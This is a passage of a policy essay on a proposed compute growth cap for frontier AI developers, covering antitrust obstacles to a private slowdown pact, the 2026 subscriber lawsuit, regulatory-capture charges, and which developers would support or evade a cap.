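By then, some of the companies' employees had gone further than their employers. In July 2026, high-ranking staff at several leading developers signed a letter acknowledging intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In wording quoted by the AI Futures Project, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to impose a limit but did not yet ask for the limit itself. OpenAI described the problem in much the same terms in November, when Altman and Brockman complained that they were making important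 safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

### Asking for a law and agreeing in private

American law allows competitors to lobby together for a limit on their output, but generally prohibits them from agreeing on one themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to restrict output is one of the clearest violations. But in *Noerr*, a 1961 case about a publicity campaign by railways against truckers, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not prohibit firms from campaigning together for a law, even if they want the law in order to hurt their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore lobby Congress jointly for a compute growth cap, and obey it once Congress had passed it. If they privately agreed to follow the same cap, they would risk damages and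 possibly prosecution.

A good motive does little to defend an agreement that limits competition. In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court answered that the Sherman Act does not allow the defense that competition itself is unreasonable, and that the engineers should take their case to Congress.

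Competitors often set private safety standards lawfully, and courts usually weigh the standards' benefits against the harm to competition. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its model code, which many governments adopted as law. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying. OpenAI's thresholds would be open to the same kind of challenge if the companies wrote them without the government.

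In September, Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in talks between developers, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

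These statements became the core of a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging a horizontal agreement (one between direct competitors) to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that a slowdown makes those subscriptions worth less. They want treble damages, which are three times the loss they can prove, and a court order to stop the coordination. If a court found that a slowdown had cost each of 20 million subscribers $5, the companies would owe $300 million in treble damages.

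The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding among themselves that competition is too dangerous, as reported in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their objection is close to the Supreme Court's answer to the engineers. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down alone and that the companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

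The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, without any internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew their coordination might be illegal. This inference is weak, since a careful company would also ask before doing something whose legality was unclear.

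The plaintiffs' bigger difficulty is showing what the companies agreed to do. Four executives can all say that AI should advance more slowly without agreeing on a rate, a date or a model to hold back. Courts generally require more than similar behaviour to infer an agreement, and these companies didn't even behave similarly, since Google released models while Anthropic delayed one. The plaintiffs will probably also struggle, as the people who sued American carmakers over pollution controls did, to identify a product that an agreement delayed. The weeks of private work that Lehane described could be more damaging. The companies have little to fear if they compared ways of monitoring models, but a discussion of release dates would be much harder to defend.

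The case has not yet reached these questions. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the dispute and take it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). At the start of December there was no sign of a ruling on whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

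A waiver from an antitrust agency would only partly protect the companies. The agency could promise not to sue, but it couldn't stop consumers from suing, and consumers brought this case. Only Congress could protect the companies fully, and the idea has met strong resistance there. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to collude.

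A mandatory limit would avoid the antitrust problem, but President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy. He also asked why industry leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. One possible reason is that a limit could raise their profits.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He said it was using fear to shape regulation in its own favour, and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. He argued that regulation aimed at companies that can afford large legal teams lets incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing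 about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

Much in the developers' proposals supports the critics. If testing, audits and security cost every developer $200 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.4% of it on compliance, and one with $1 billion would spend 20%. The agency that set capability thresholds would depend on the leading developers for expertise, which would give them influence over the thresholds. Amodei also wants export controls on chips and limits on Chinese access to data centres abroad, which would hold back foreign rivals that an American law could not reach. Texas oil producers similarly wanted limits on imports to protect their quotas.

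Anthropic already does much of what Amodei would make compulsory. Mowshowitz points out that the major developers already test their models before release, and he doubts that audits or risk reports would be strict enough to constrain a company that wanted to evade them. He also says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's AI law, SB 53, while keeping its own separate policy. If he is right, a law based on the first three principles could require little change from Anthropic and more from less careful rivals. Amodei also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

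All of this is consistent with Amodei being sincere. An executive who fears AI can still prefer the version of a rule that suits his company, as DuPont preferred limits on CFCs that left room for its substitutes.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it delayed its next model before any law required it to, and while Google was still releasing new ones. They can argue that a firm that only wanted to restrain its competitors would have waited until the rule covered them too. This argument has some force, but the delay has lasted only weeks so far, and the rules it helps to promote could last for years. A company that expected to profit from those rules might accept a six-week delay to gain credibility.

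Another reply is that smaller firms would be exempt. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier developers, and OpenAI proposed in 2023 to exempt models below a significant capability threshold from licences and audits. This largely answers the complaint that the rules would crush ordinary start-ups such as Argil, which do not train models at the frontier. It offers less protection to the companies that incumbents have most reason to fear, those hoping to reach the frontier, because they would lose the exemption just as they began to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

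Amodei's position on state law and lawsuits is harder to reconcile with regulatory capture. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from liability for harm they cause. An industry that had captured its regulator would usually ask for a single national rule that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. He would also let regulators block Anthropic's own training runs, which is a dangerous power to give officials the company can't control.

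Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched this. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that an Anthropic draft bill that became known in October would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that the company lobbies for minimal oversight regardless of what Amodei writes in his essays. The company may have changed its mind between October and November, or the draft may have been an opening position in a negotiation. But a draft bill is better evidence of what a company wants than an essay is, because politicians vote on bills.

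According to the same TechCrunch report, METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced almost twice as fast over the past year, mainly because the company was using its own AI, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Withholding evidence doesn't show whether a company is slowing down for safety or using safety as a cover, because either kind of company could have secrets worth keeping.

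Many of the other facts also fit both readings. A developer that is frightened of AI and one that wants to restrain competition would both insist that the rules bind their rivals, ask for export controls, and support a common measure of capability and an exemption for small firms. The waiver request fits both readings because developers need to talk to each other whether they want to coordinate on safety or collude. The readings differ more in what they predict developers will do when a sacrifice becomes large. If Anthropic extends its delay in January while Google pulls ahead and there is no prospect of a law, the capture theory will be hard to reconcile with that decision.

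## Which developers would support a compute growth cap

If commercial interest decides who supports a compute growth cap, developers should split by how easily they can grow, who pays for that growth and where their baselines would fall. Most real companies are a mixture of types. Google and Anthropic both train frontier models, but Google also sells cloud computing and can pay for much of its growth from profits, while Anthropic depends on outside investors.

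### Who can afford to keep growing

A developer loses least under a cap if it would have struggled to grow anyway. The cost of the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, so developers that have to keep raising money are closest to this position. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, according to Infobae's *¿Podrá el auge de la IA generar suficientes ingresos para ser sostenible?* (2026), a Spanish version of an article from The Economist. The article estimates that AI will need about $3 trillion in revenue by 2030 for the planned data centres to earn a normal return. A cap would let a developer stop multiplying its training budget without falling behind rivals under the same cap.

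A developer that has raised outside capital also has reasons to oppose a cap, because its investors expect growth and it may already have promised their money to suppliers. Handley (2026), in *Anthropic firmó compromisos por casi USD 900.000 millones para desarrollar su infraestructura*, reports that Anthropic has signed commitments of almost $900 billion for computing infrastructure. Under a cap on training, Anthropic could still use this infrastructure to serve customers, but only if it found enough of them. A developer in this position is likely to become more open to a cap when raising money gets harder, and to insist that the cap exclude inference.

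A company with large profits from another business has less to gain from a cap, because it could no longer use those profits to outspend everyone else. In Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a podcast interview, Mark Zuckerberg recalls committing $100 billion or $200 billion before Meta had seen the models it was paying for. Meta's model code-named Watermelon uses about ten times as much compute as its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*. At 58% growth a year, that increase would have taken five years.

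Cloud companies earn money from chips whatever their customers use them for, so a cap on training should cost them less than a limit on building data centres. It could still reduce their revenue. Suppose a cloud company rents out 100 units of compute, 25 of them for training frontier models, and a cap cuts the 25 to 10. The company can rent out the other 15 for running finished models, but if the extra supply lowers the price of all compute by 10%, its revenue falls by 10% even though all 100 units are still rented. If demand for running models is growing fast, the price may not fall at all.

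### A leader and a follower

The table is again for a leader whose largest training run uses 5×10²⁶ FLOP and a follower whose largest uses 10²⁶. It compares two versions of a cap that lets compute grow by a factor of 1.58 a year. One version applies that rate to each developer's own baseline, and the other applies it to a common ceiling that starts at the leader's level.

| Years after the start | Leader, own baseline | Follower, own baseline | Either one, common ceiling |
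| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5×10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 5×10²⁶ |
| 1 | 7.9×10²⁶ | 1.6×10²⁶ | 7.9×10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.3×10²⁷ | 2.5×10²⁶ | 1.3×10²⁷ |
| 3 | 2.0×10²⁷ | 4.0×10²⁶ | 2.0×10²⁷ |

If the cap limits each developer's growth from its own baseline, the leader keeps its five-to-one advantage for as long as the cap lasts. Under a common ceiling, the follower may train a run of up to 7.9×10²⁶ FLOP in the first year, if it can find the chips and money for a run almost eight times as large as its last. If it grew fivefold a year, the recent trend, it would catch up with the leader after about 17 months. With no cap and both developers growing fivefold a year, the leader would keep its five-to-one advantage.

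The leader would therefore probably favor a cap that limits each developer's growth from its own baseline, and may well prefer no cap to a common ceiling. The follower would probably favor the common ceiling, and may even prefer it to no cap, unless it expects to overtake the leader without a cap.

Both will also argue about the baseline date. If each developer's baseline is its own past compute, a developer that holds back before the rule begins is put at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers have each trained with 2×10²⁶ FLOP. One rushes through a run of 10²⁷ before the baseline date, and the other postpones its next run to work on safety, as Anthropic has done. The cap then locks in a five-to-one gap in favour of the developer that rushed. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say any such policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious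 developers. A cap with these baselines would disadvantage them unless the regulator chose a date before anyone expected a rule, or gave credit for voluntary delays.

The two designs differ even more for a company that has never trained a large model. Its baseline is zero, and 58% growth on zero is zero, so a regulator would have to give it a starting allowance. If that allowance were 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would need eight and a half years to reach the level where the leader began, and the leader would stay 50 times ahead if both grew as fast as the cap allowed. A common ceiling creates no legal barrier to catching up. It also makes the frontier cheaper to reach, because after three years the ceiling would be 2×10²⁷ FLOP, about 1/31 of what the leader would be using at the trend rate. Incumbents under a common ceiling can therefore be expected to worry about newcomers and look for other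 barriers, such as expensive licences.

### Foreign rivals and free models

Every American developer should want China's compute growth limited too, whether by the cap or by export controls. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead at six or seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that restricting American compute would probably shrink the lead but not eliminate it. If American developers come to believe this, they should insist less on limiting China's compute first.

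Some developers release their models openly, so that anyone can run or adapt them. A free model that is almost as good as a paid one limits what other developers can charge, much as passengers sharing cars limited what bus companies could gain from regulation. Developers of paid models should therefore want a cap to cover open models too. An open developer that uses much less compute than a common cap allows has a reason to support the cap, because it would slow only the developer's paid rivals, although the developer would also have fewer advances to copy.

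Open developers have reason to oppose Nardo's effective training footprint, which counts the compute of any earlier model a new one builds on. Under this method, a company that spent 10²⁶ FLOP improving an open model trained with 5×10²⁶ FLOP would have to report 6×10²⁶ FLOP, which makes open models less useful to other companies.

### Predictions that could fail

| Type of developer | Predicted position | Evidence against the prediction |
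| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader with much compute | Supports a cap with own baselines that also binds rivals | It asks for a common ceiling when own baselines are available |
| Fast-growing follower | Opposes own baselines, accepts a common ceiling at the leader's level | It supports own baselines, or fights the common ceiling just as hard |
| Developer of open models | Accepts a ceiling far above its own runs, opposes counting earlier models | It opposes the ceiling, or supports counting earlier models |
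| Seller of cloud computing | Prefers a cap on training to a limit on data centres | It supports a halt to construction in order to avoid a training cap |
| Developer dependent on outside capital | Becomes more favourable as money gets scarcer | Its support falls when funding tightens |

When a company fits several types, the predictions about it can conflict. A change in its position is then more informative than the position itself, for example if Meta came to favour a cap after its spending slowed.

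### How the record compares

Meta's behaviour fits the prediction for a fast-growing follower with its own money. Zuckerberg and his AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argued that developers should keep advancing while they build stronger safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. They also defended Meta's decision to use most of its compute to serve people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself. This resembles Larsen and Dean's cap on the share of compute used for research, but a company with billions of users could accept such a cap more easily than most. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, mentions the cynical reading that Meta has generally been better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

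Developers' reliance on outside capital is only loosely linked to their support for a cap. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all raise large sums from investors, and the leaders of all three have backed slower progress in some form. But Amodei first called for it in September, when Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion, so a shortage of money can't have been the main reason. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of the listing. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its decisions might go against their expectations. This is some evidence that its concern for safety is more than marketing, though prospectuses usually list almost every conceivable risk.

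Investors did not clearly punish Anthropic for delaying its next model. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. But they had fallen below their offer price the week before, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

Anthropic's delay doesn't fit the profit-based prediction that a leader would wait for a rule that binds its rivals. The more the delay set Anthropic back, the more it counts against that prediction. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that six weeks without pretraining, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. By the same model, Anthropic's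 14-day wait before using a new model to help build others would have a larger effect, delaying full automation of its AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Both setbacks are small, so they count only mildly against the prediction.

Several positions are too vague to test. Hassabis's support for pacing is surprising given Google's chips and profits, but Google has kept releasing models. Musk replied to Amodei in three words, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the reply outlined no specific policy. Asianet Newsable places Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, among those who want more deliberate progress without stopping. Microsoft is a very large seller of cloud computing, but his position could fit either a cap on training or no cap at all.

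No one can test the predictions about baselines yet either, because no developer has proposed a baseline. The closest hint comes from Amodei, who compared a speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The first SALT agreement, in 1972, largely froze each side's missile launchers at the number it already had, which in effect gave each side its own baseline. But Amodei was discussing a deal between countries, and he may have meant only that rivals can agree on limits.

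Outsiders also don't know who the leader is. xAI's Grok 4 is only the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, and Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI will be hard to catch. The company with the most compute may therefore not have the best models. That company would gain most if each company's cap were set from its own baseline, while a company whose advantage is better algorithms would care less about how much compute the others could use. Audited disclosures of the kind Larsen and Dean propose would show which companies are in which position.

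### Compute limits or capability thresholds

Amodei would rather block models above certain capability thresholds than cap compute. This seems at first to count against the prediction that a leading developer would support a cap, because a cap that limits each developer's growth from its own baseline might protect Anthropic's position.

There are good safety reasons for his choice. Some models trained with little compute may still be dangerous, so *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as an initial filter to decide which models need a closer look. Amodei's June plan would use it in roughly this way. The AI Futures Project adds that a rule based on risk gives companies a reason to use safer but more expensive methods and to withdraw a model that misbehaves.

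Thresholds could also suit Anthropic commercially. Suppose two developers reach a threshold on the same day. One has a large safety team and satisfies the evaluators in two months, while the other takes eight. The faster one gains six months, whereas a compute cap would not have rewarded its better safety work. Anthropic is known for safety and might expect to be the faster one. Thresholds would also let it keep training on the chips it has contracted for.

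The arguments for basing rules on compute are mostly practical. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) points out that a developer can estimate compute before training and a regulator can verify it afterwards, and that a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Lifland also thinks limits on research compute are more promising than Amodei's thresholds. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors to declare their models safe. It also warns that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, while a compute limit would apply to all frontier developers equally.

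That last danger should worry Anthropic more than most developers, because people close to Trump have attacked it. Anthropic prefers thresholds anyway, which is modest evidence that the safety reasons matter to it. Amodei has tried to reduce the danger by asking for a well-defined process for deciding whether to block a model.

In Anthropic's case, safety and advantage are also hard to separate in principle. Amodei argues that good safety practices spread to other companies through competition, and that this works better when Anthropic is ahead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anyone who believes this will see protecting Anthropic's lead as partly a safety measure. If a rival began to pass safety evaluations sooner than Anthropic, and Anthropic then switched to favouring compute limits, advantage would look like a better explanation than safety.

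### How AI developers differ from earlier incumbents

Training compute is an input, not a product like oil or cars, so a cap on it would raise prices only indirectly, by delaying better models. The quota rent may therefore be small, which makes developers less likely to support a cap.

On the other hand, a cap on an input can save developers a lot of money. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on their largest run. If each raises its spending 3.5 times to keep up with the other, both will spend $35 billion next year, and neither will gain customers from the other. Under the cap, with chips still improving, each would spend about $10.6 billion and save $24.4 billion. The true saving would be smaller, because some of the extra spending would have attracted new customers to both developers. The airlines that agreed to fly fewer half-empty planes cooperated for much the same reason.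 ChinaTalk also points out that each step up in capability requires multiplying compute, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less capability than one might expect. Overall, because compute is an input, developers are probably somewhat more likely to support a cap, at least those that haven't already committed the money.

A leader may also expect a decisive gain from continuing, and this makes its support much less likely. No Texan oil company could hope that one more well would put it permanently ahead of every rival, but a developer whose AI learned to build its own successors might. Let *K* be what a company is worth under a cap, *W* what it is worth if it wins an open race, *L* what it is worth if it loses, and *q* its chance of winning. Without a cap it can expect

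*N* = *q* × *W* + (1 − *q*) × *L*.

Suppose a developer would get 100 under the cap (*K*), 400 from winning the race (*W*) and 50 from losing it (*L*). A leader with an even chance of winning expects 225 from the race and should oppose the cap. A follower with a 10% chance expects 85 and should support it. So if the prize for winning is large enough, a follower may support a cap more readily than a leader, even though basing each developer's limit on its own baseline favours the leader.

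Amodei calls a pause undesirable partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether he objects mainly because he fears losing the race, or also because he gives heavy weight to the benefits he expects from AI.

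Developers share the danger that a cap would reduce, and this makes support more likely. If an open race carries a probability *x* of a disaster that destroys the company, and a cap would remove that danger completely, the company should support the cap when

*x* > 1 − *K*/*N*.

For the leader with an even chance of winning, *x* would have to exceed 56%. Infobae reports that one of Anthropic's safety leaders puts the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10%. A company that put the chance of disaster at 10% would support the cap on profit grounds only if it thought its chance of winning was below about 17%. But a company's owners and employees would also die in such a disaster, and most of them presumably value their lives more than the share price, so their support could be much stronger than the formula implies.

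The shared danger gives a company much less reason to slow down alone than to support a law. If four developers each add 5 percentage points to the risk, a company that stops by itself removes 5 points, while a law that stops all four removes 20. A developer could sincerely ask for the law and keep racing until it passes. The employees made a similar argument in their July letter, and Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. The letter's signers included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Meta's chief executive argues against slowing down, so Zhao's signature suggests that concern about the danger doesn't depend only on an employer's commercial position.

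## How developers would behave under a compute growth cap

Once a cap looks likely, developers will start preparing for it, whether or not they wanted it. The historical cases suggest what they would do at each stage, though AI could pass through them much faster than oil or taxis did.

### Before the cap starts

Developers will probably try to enlarge their baselines first, as Braniff did when it rushed to claim air routes before regulation returned. If each developer's limit grows by 58% a year from its own largest run, doubling that run before the baseline date would keep a developer's limit 18 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been for as long as the cap lasts. The bigger run might be worth paying for even if it loses money as a product, because it raises the developer's limit in later years.

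Announcing a cap early can therefore speed up the growth it is meant to slow. Suppose developers expect a cap in a year's time and expand their largest runs tenfold in that year instead of fivefold. After two years under the cap, those runs would be 25 times today's size, compared with 12.5 times without the rush and 125 times without a cap. The rush would undo part of the cap's effect, but most of it would remain.

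Developers can also generate training data before a cap begins and save it for later. The AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a pause might do this, and a growth cap gives them the same incentive if it doesn't count compute used before the cap began.

### Once the cap binds

Airlines that could not compete on fares added flights. Similarly, developers that cannot train much larger models will compete on whatever the cap does not limit, including algorithms, data, staff and the compute used to run finished models. They will also have money to spend on these, because the cap nearly freezes the budget for their largest training runs.

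A cap on the largest training run would not limit most research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and to training that did not directly produce a released model. Developers could expand this work unless the cap counted it too.

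Developers could also use more compute on each answer, as reasoning models do. By one estimate, switching to reasoning models brings as much benefit as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which would take five years under the cap.

Better algorithms would continue to add to capability under the cap. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. If the factor is 3 and compute grows fivefold a year without the cap, the combined effect equals a 15-fold annual increase in compute. With the cap, it equals a 4.7-fold increase. Growth therefore falls from 1.18 orders of magnitude a year to 0.68, or by about 42%. If the factor is 10, growth falls by only 29%. To cancel the cap's effect, developers would have to raise the factor from 3 to about 9.5, or from 10 to about 32.

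It isn't clear whether developers could make up for a shortage of compute by hiring more researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace research compute. In its main model the two are strong substitutes, so extra people or AI agents could make up for the shortage. In an alternative model, which assumes that experiments must grow with frontier models to be useful, extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute.

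Chinese developers offer some evidence of how firms would respond to a cap, since American export rules have limited their access to the best chips. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) argues that this pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find ways to match leading models at a fraction of the cost. But DeepSeek could also learn from its American rivals, and under a universal cap there would be no unrestricted leader to copy.

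### How much compute new algorithms need

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* tests more systematically whether developers could shift their rivalry to algorithms. Its author, Peter Barnett, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it and added up the operations used to train all the models in that paper. He also recorded the capacity of the researchers' hardware, in operations per second.

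The transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently. However, researchers needed a lot of hardware to test them.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under various caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them. So would a cap of eight H100s, a type of AI chip.

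Both limits are far stricter than a growth cap because they cover all of a researcher's experiments. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute behind each innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. A ceiling of 5×10²⁶ FLOP on training runs that year would be 500 times higher. If the ceiling then rose by 58% a year and innovations kept to their trend, the compute behind the median innovation would reach it after about 13 years. A growth cap would barely restrict the search for new algorithms unless it also covered experiments.

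The study may understate how much compute innovation takes, because it leaves out failed experiments, later tests on larger models, secret work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything developers do after pretraining. But leading researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that suit smaller models.

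A bigger problem is that the study counts innovations without measuring how much each one is worth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models, they estimated that switching to transformers improved efficiency 352-fold. This switch and a better rule for balancing model size against data together accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Developers might also miss valuable ideas that look unimpressive in small tests.

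Both studies can be right, since the transformer took little compute to discover and became far more valuable at large scale. Developers under a growth cap would keep the scale they had already reached, so they would lose mainly the ideas that bring large gains only in much larger models. The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Developers will probably shift much of their rivalry to algorithms, and the cap will slow algorithmic progress somewhat. If new methods are more useful to developers with more compute, a cap based on each developer's own baseline would also protect the leader's advantage in using them.

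### Exemptions and mergers

Texas exempted its least productive wells from quotas, and New York still issues new licences for wheelchair-accessible cars. Developers will likewise ask for exemptions, perhaps for medical models, military work and safety research.

Safety research has the best claim to an exemption but is the hardest to define. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities in ways a regulator could not easily separate. It suggests requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

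A cap can also give developers a reason to merge. If two developers with equal limits can combine them for a single run, a merger immediately doubles the permitted size, a doubling that would otherwise take 18 months. New York guarded against something similar in 1937 by separating owner-drivers' taxi licences from those of fleets. A common ceiling on every run removes this motive, because buying a rival does not raise the ceiling.

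### A market in compute allowances

A regulator could let developers trade allowances without buying whole companies. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes a similar system inside Google, which allocates several hundred thousand AI chips among teams through a market. But Google's teams have a common owner, and competing developers might refuse to sell to each other at any reasonable price.

Bornstein and Bedi propose a market between companies, based on carbon trading. They would limit the compute that runs models for customers but exempt training, because they think a cap on all development would be too harsh and would damage research. They aim to reduce energy use and help smaller companies. A compute growth cap would restrict training instead, so their proposal is mainly useful here as an example of how trading might work.

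Each company would receive free allowances equal to

*O* × *B* × *C*,

where *O* is the number of operations it performs, *B* is a benchmark for the electricity each operation should need, and *C* is an adjustment, normally 1. A company that uses less electricity per operation than the benchmark has allowances left over and can sell them or save them for later years. But a company that performs more operations also receives more allowances. The formula therefore rewards efficiency without fixing a total, and it gives companies a reason to enlarge their baselines every year.

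To predict how a company would respond, Bornstein and Bedi assume that more compute reduces a model's errors, with diminishing returns. A company that uses *x* units of compute and receives allowances for *F* units has a payoff of

−1/*x*^*k* − *a* × *x* + *b* × (*F* − *x*).

Here *k* controls how fast errors fall, *a* is the cost of a unit of compute and *b* is the price of an allowance. The last term is what the company earns by selling spare allowances, or pays for extra ones if it is negative. The payoff is highest when

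*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1)).

If *k* is 1 and *a* is 0.01, a company uses 10 units when there is no scheme and *b* is zero. An allowance price of 0.01 cuts this to 7.1 units. The company gains from the scheme if it receives free allowances for at least 8.3 units, or 83% of its earlier use, and loses if it receives fewer.

The number of allowances does not appear in the formula for *x*. Because the model fixes the price of allowances, they work like a tax of *b* on each unit plus a lump-sum payment of *b* × *F*. If every company in the example received allowances for 10 units, all of them would want to sell. In a real market, the price would then fall until use matched the total allowed.

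The model also covers a single year, with no saved allowances, and each company in the model cares only about its own results. A developer in a race also cares about its rivals' results, so it might buy allowances it didn't need, or refuse to sell spare ones, to hold a competitor back.

Owners of valuable allowances will defend the cap, as medallion owners defended the taxi limit, and those who paid full price would be caught in the transitional gains trap. But the trap should be weaker in AI. In the earlier example, a medallion sold for 20 years' income. If buyers of compute allowances wanted a 10% return and expected a 30% chance each year of the cap ending, they would pay only two and a half years' income. With less to lose, they would be less likely to fight to keep the cap.

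### What would weaken the cap

Suppliers outside the limit did the most damage to New York's taxi medallions, and foreign oil gradually reduced what Texan wells could pump. For AI, the outsiders might be Chinese developers, American companies too small for the rules to cover, or developers that rent data centres abroad. An outsider whose largest training run is a tenth of the permitted size would reach the limit in two years if its compute grew fivefold a year and the limit grew by 58% a year. An outsider starting at a hundredth would take four years.

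A cap would also hold back some of these outsiders, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

Buyers and politicians will notice a difference in model quality sooner than a difference in compute. Cheap flights within California and Texas helped discredit airline regulation because anyone could compare the fares. People can compare AI models on the day of release. An uncapped developer that started level with a capped one could be using ten times as much training compute two years later. If its models were clearly better, the capped developer's customers would lobby to repeal the cap.

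A leading developer might also break with the others, as United did over air routes. This would be most likely if it had spare money or chips and a good chance of winning a race without a cap. The temptation would grow each year. After two years, a developer that had kept buying chips at the trend rate and used them to serve customers could switch enough of them to training for a run ten times the legal limit. The AI Futures Project worries about such a build-up under international agreements, because it could cause a very rapid acceleration if an agreement collapsed.

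A government can end the cap even if every developer still obeys it. Texas raised its quotas to 100% when it wanted more oil, and a president might want faster AI for military or economic reasons. The AI Futures Project itself suggests that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

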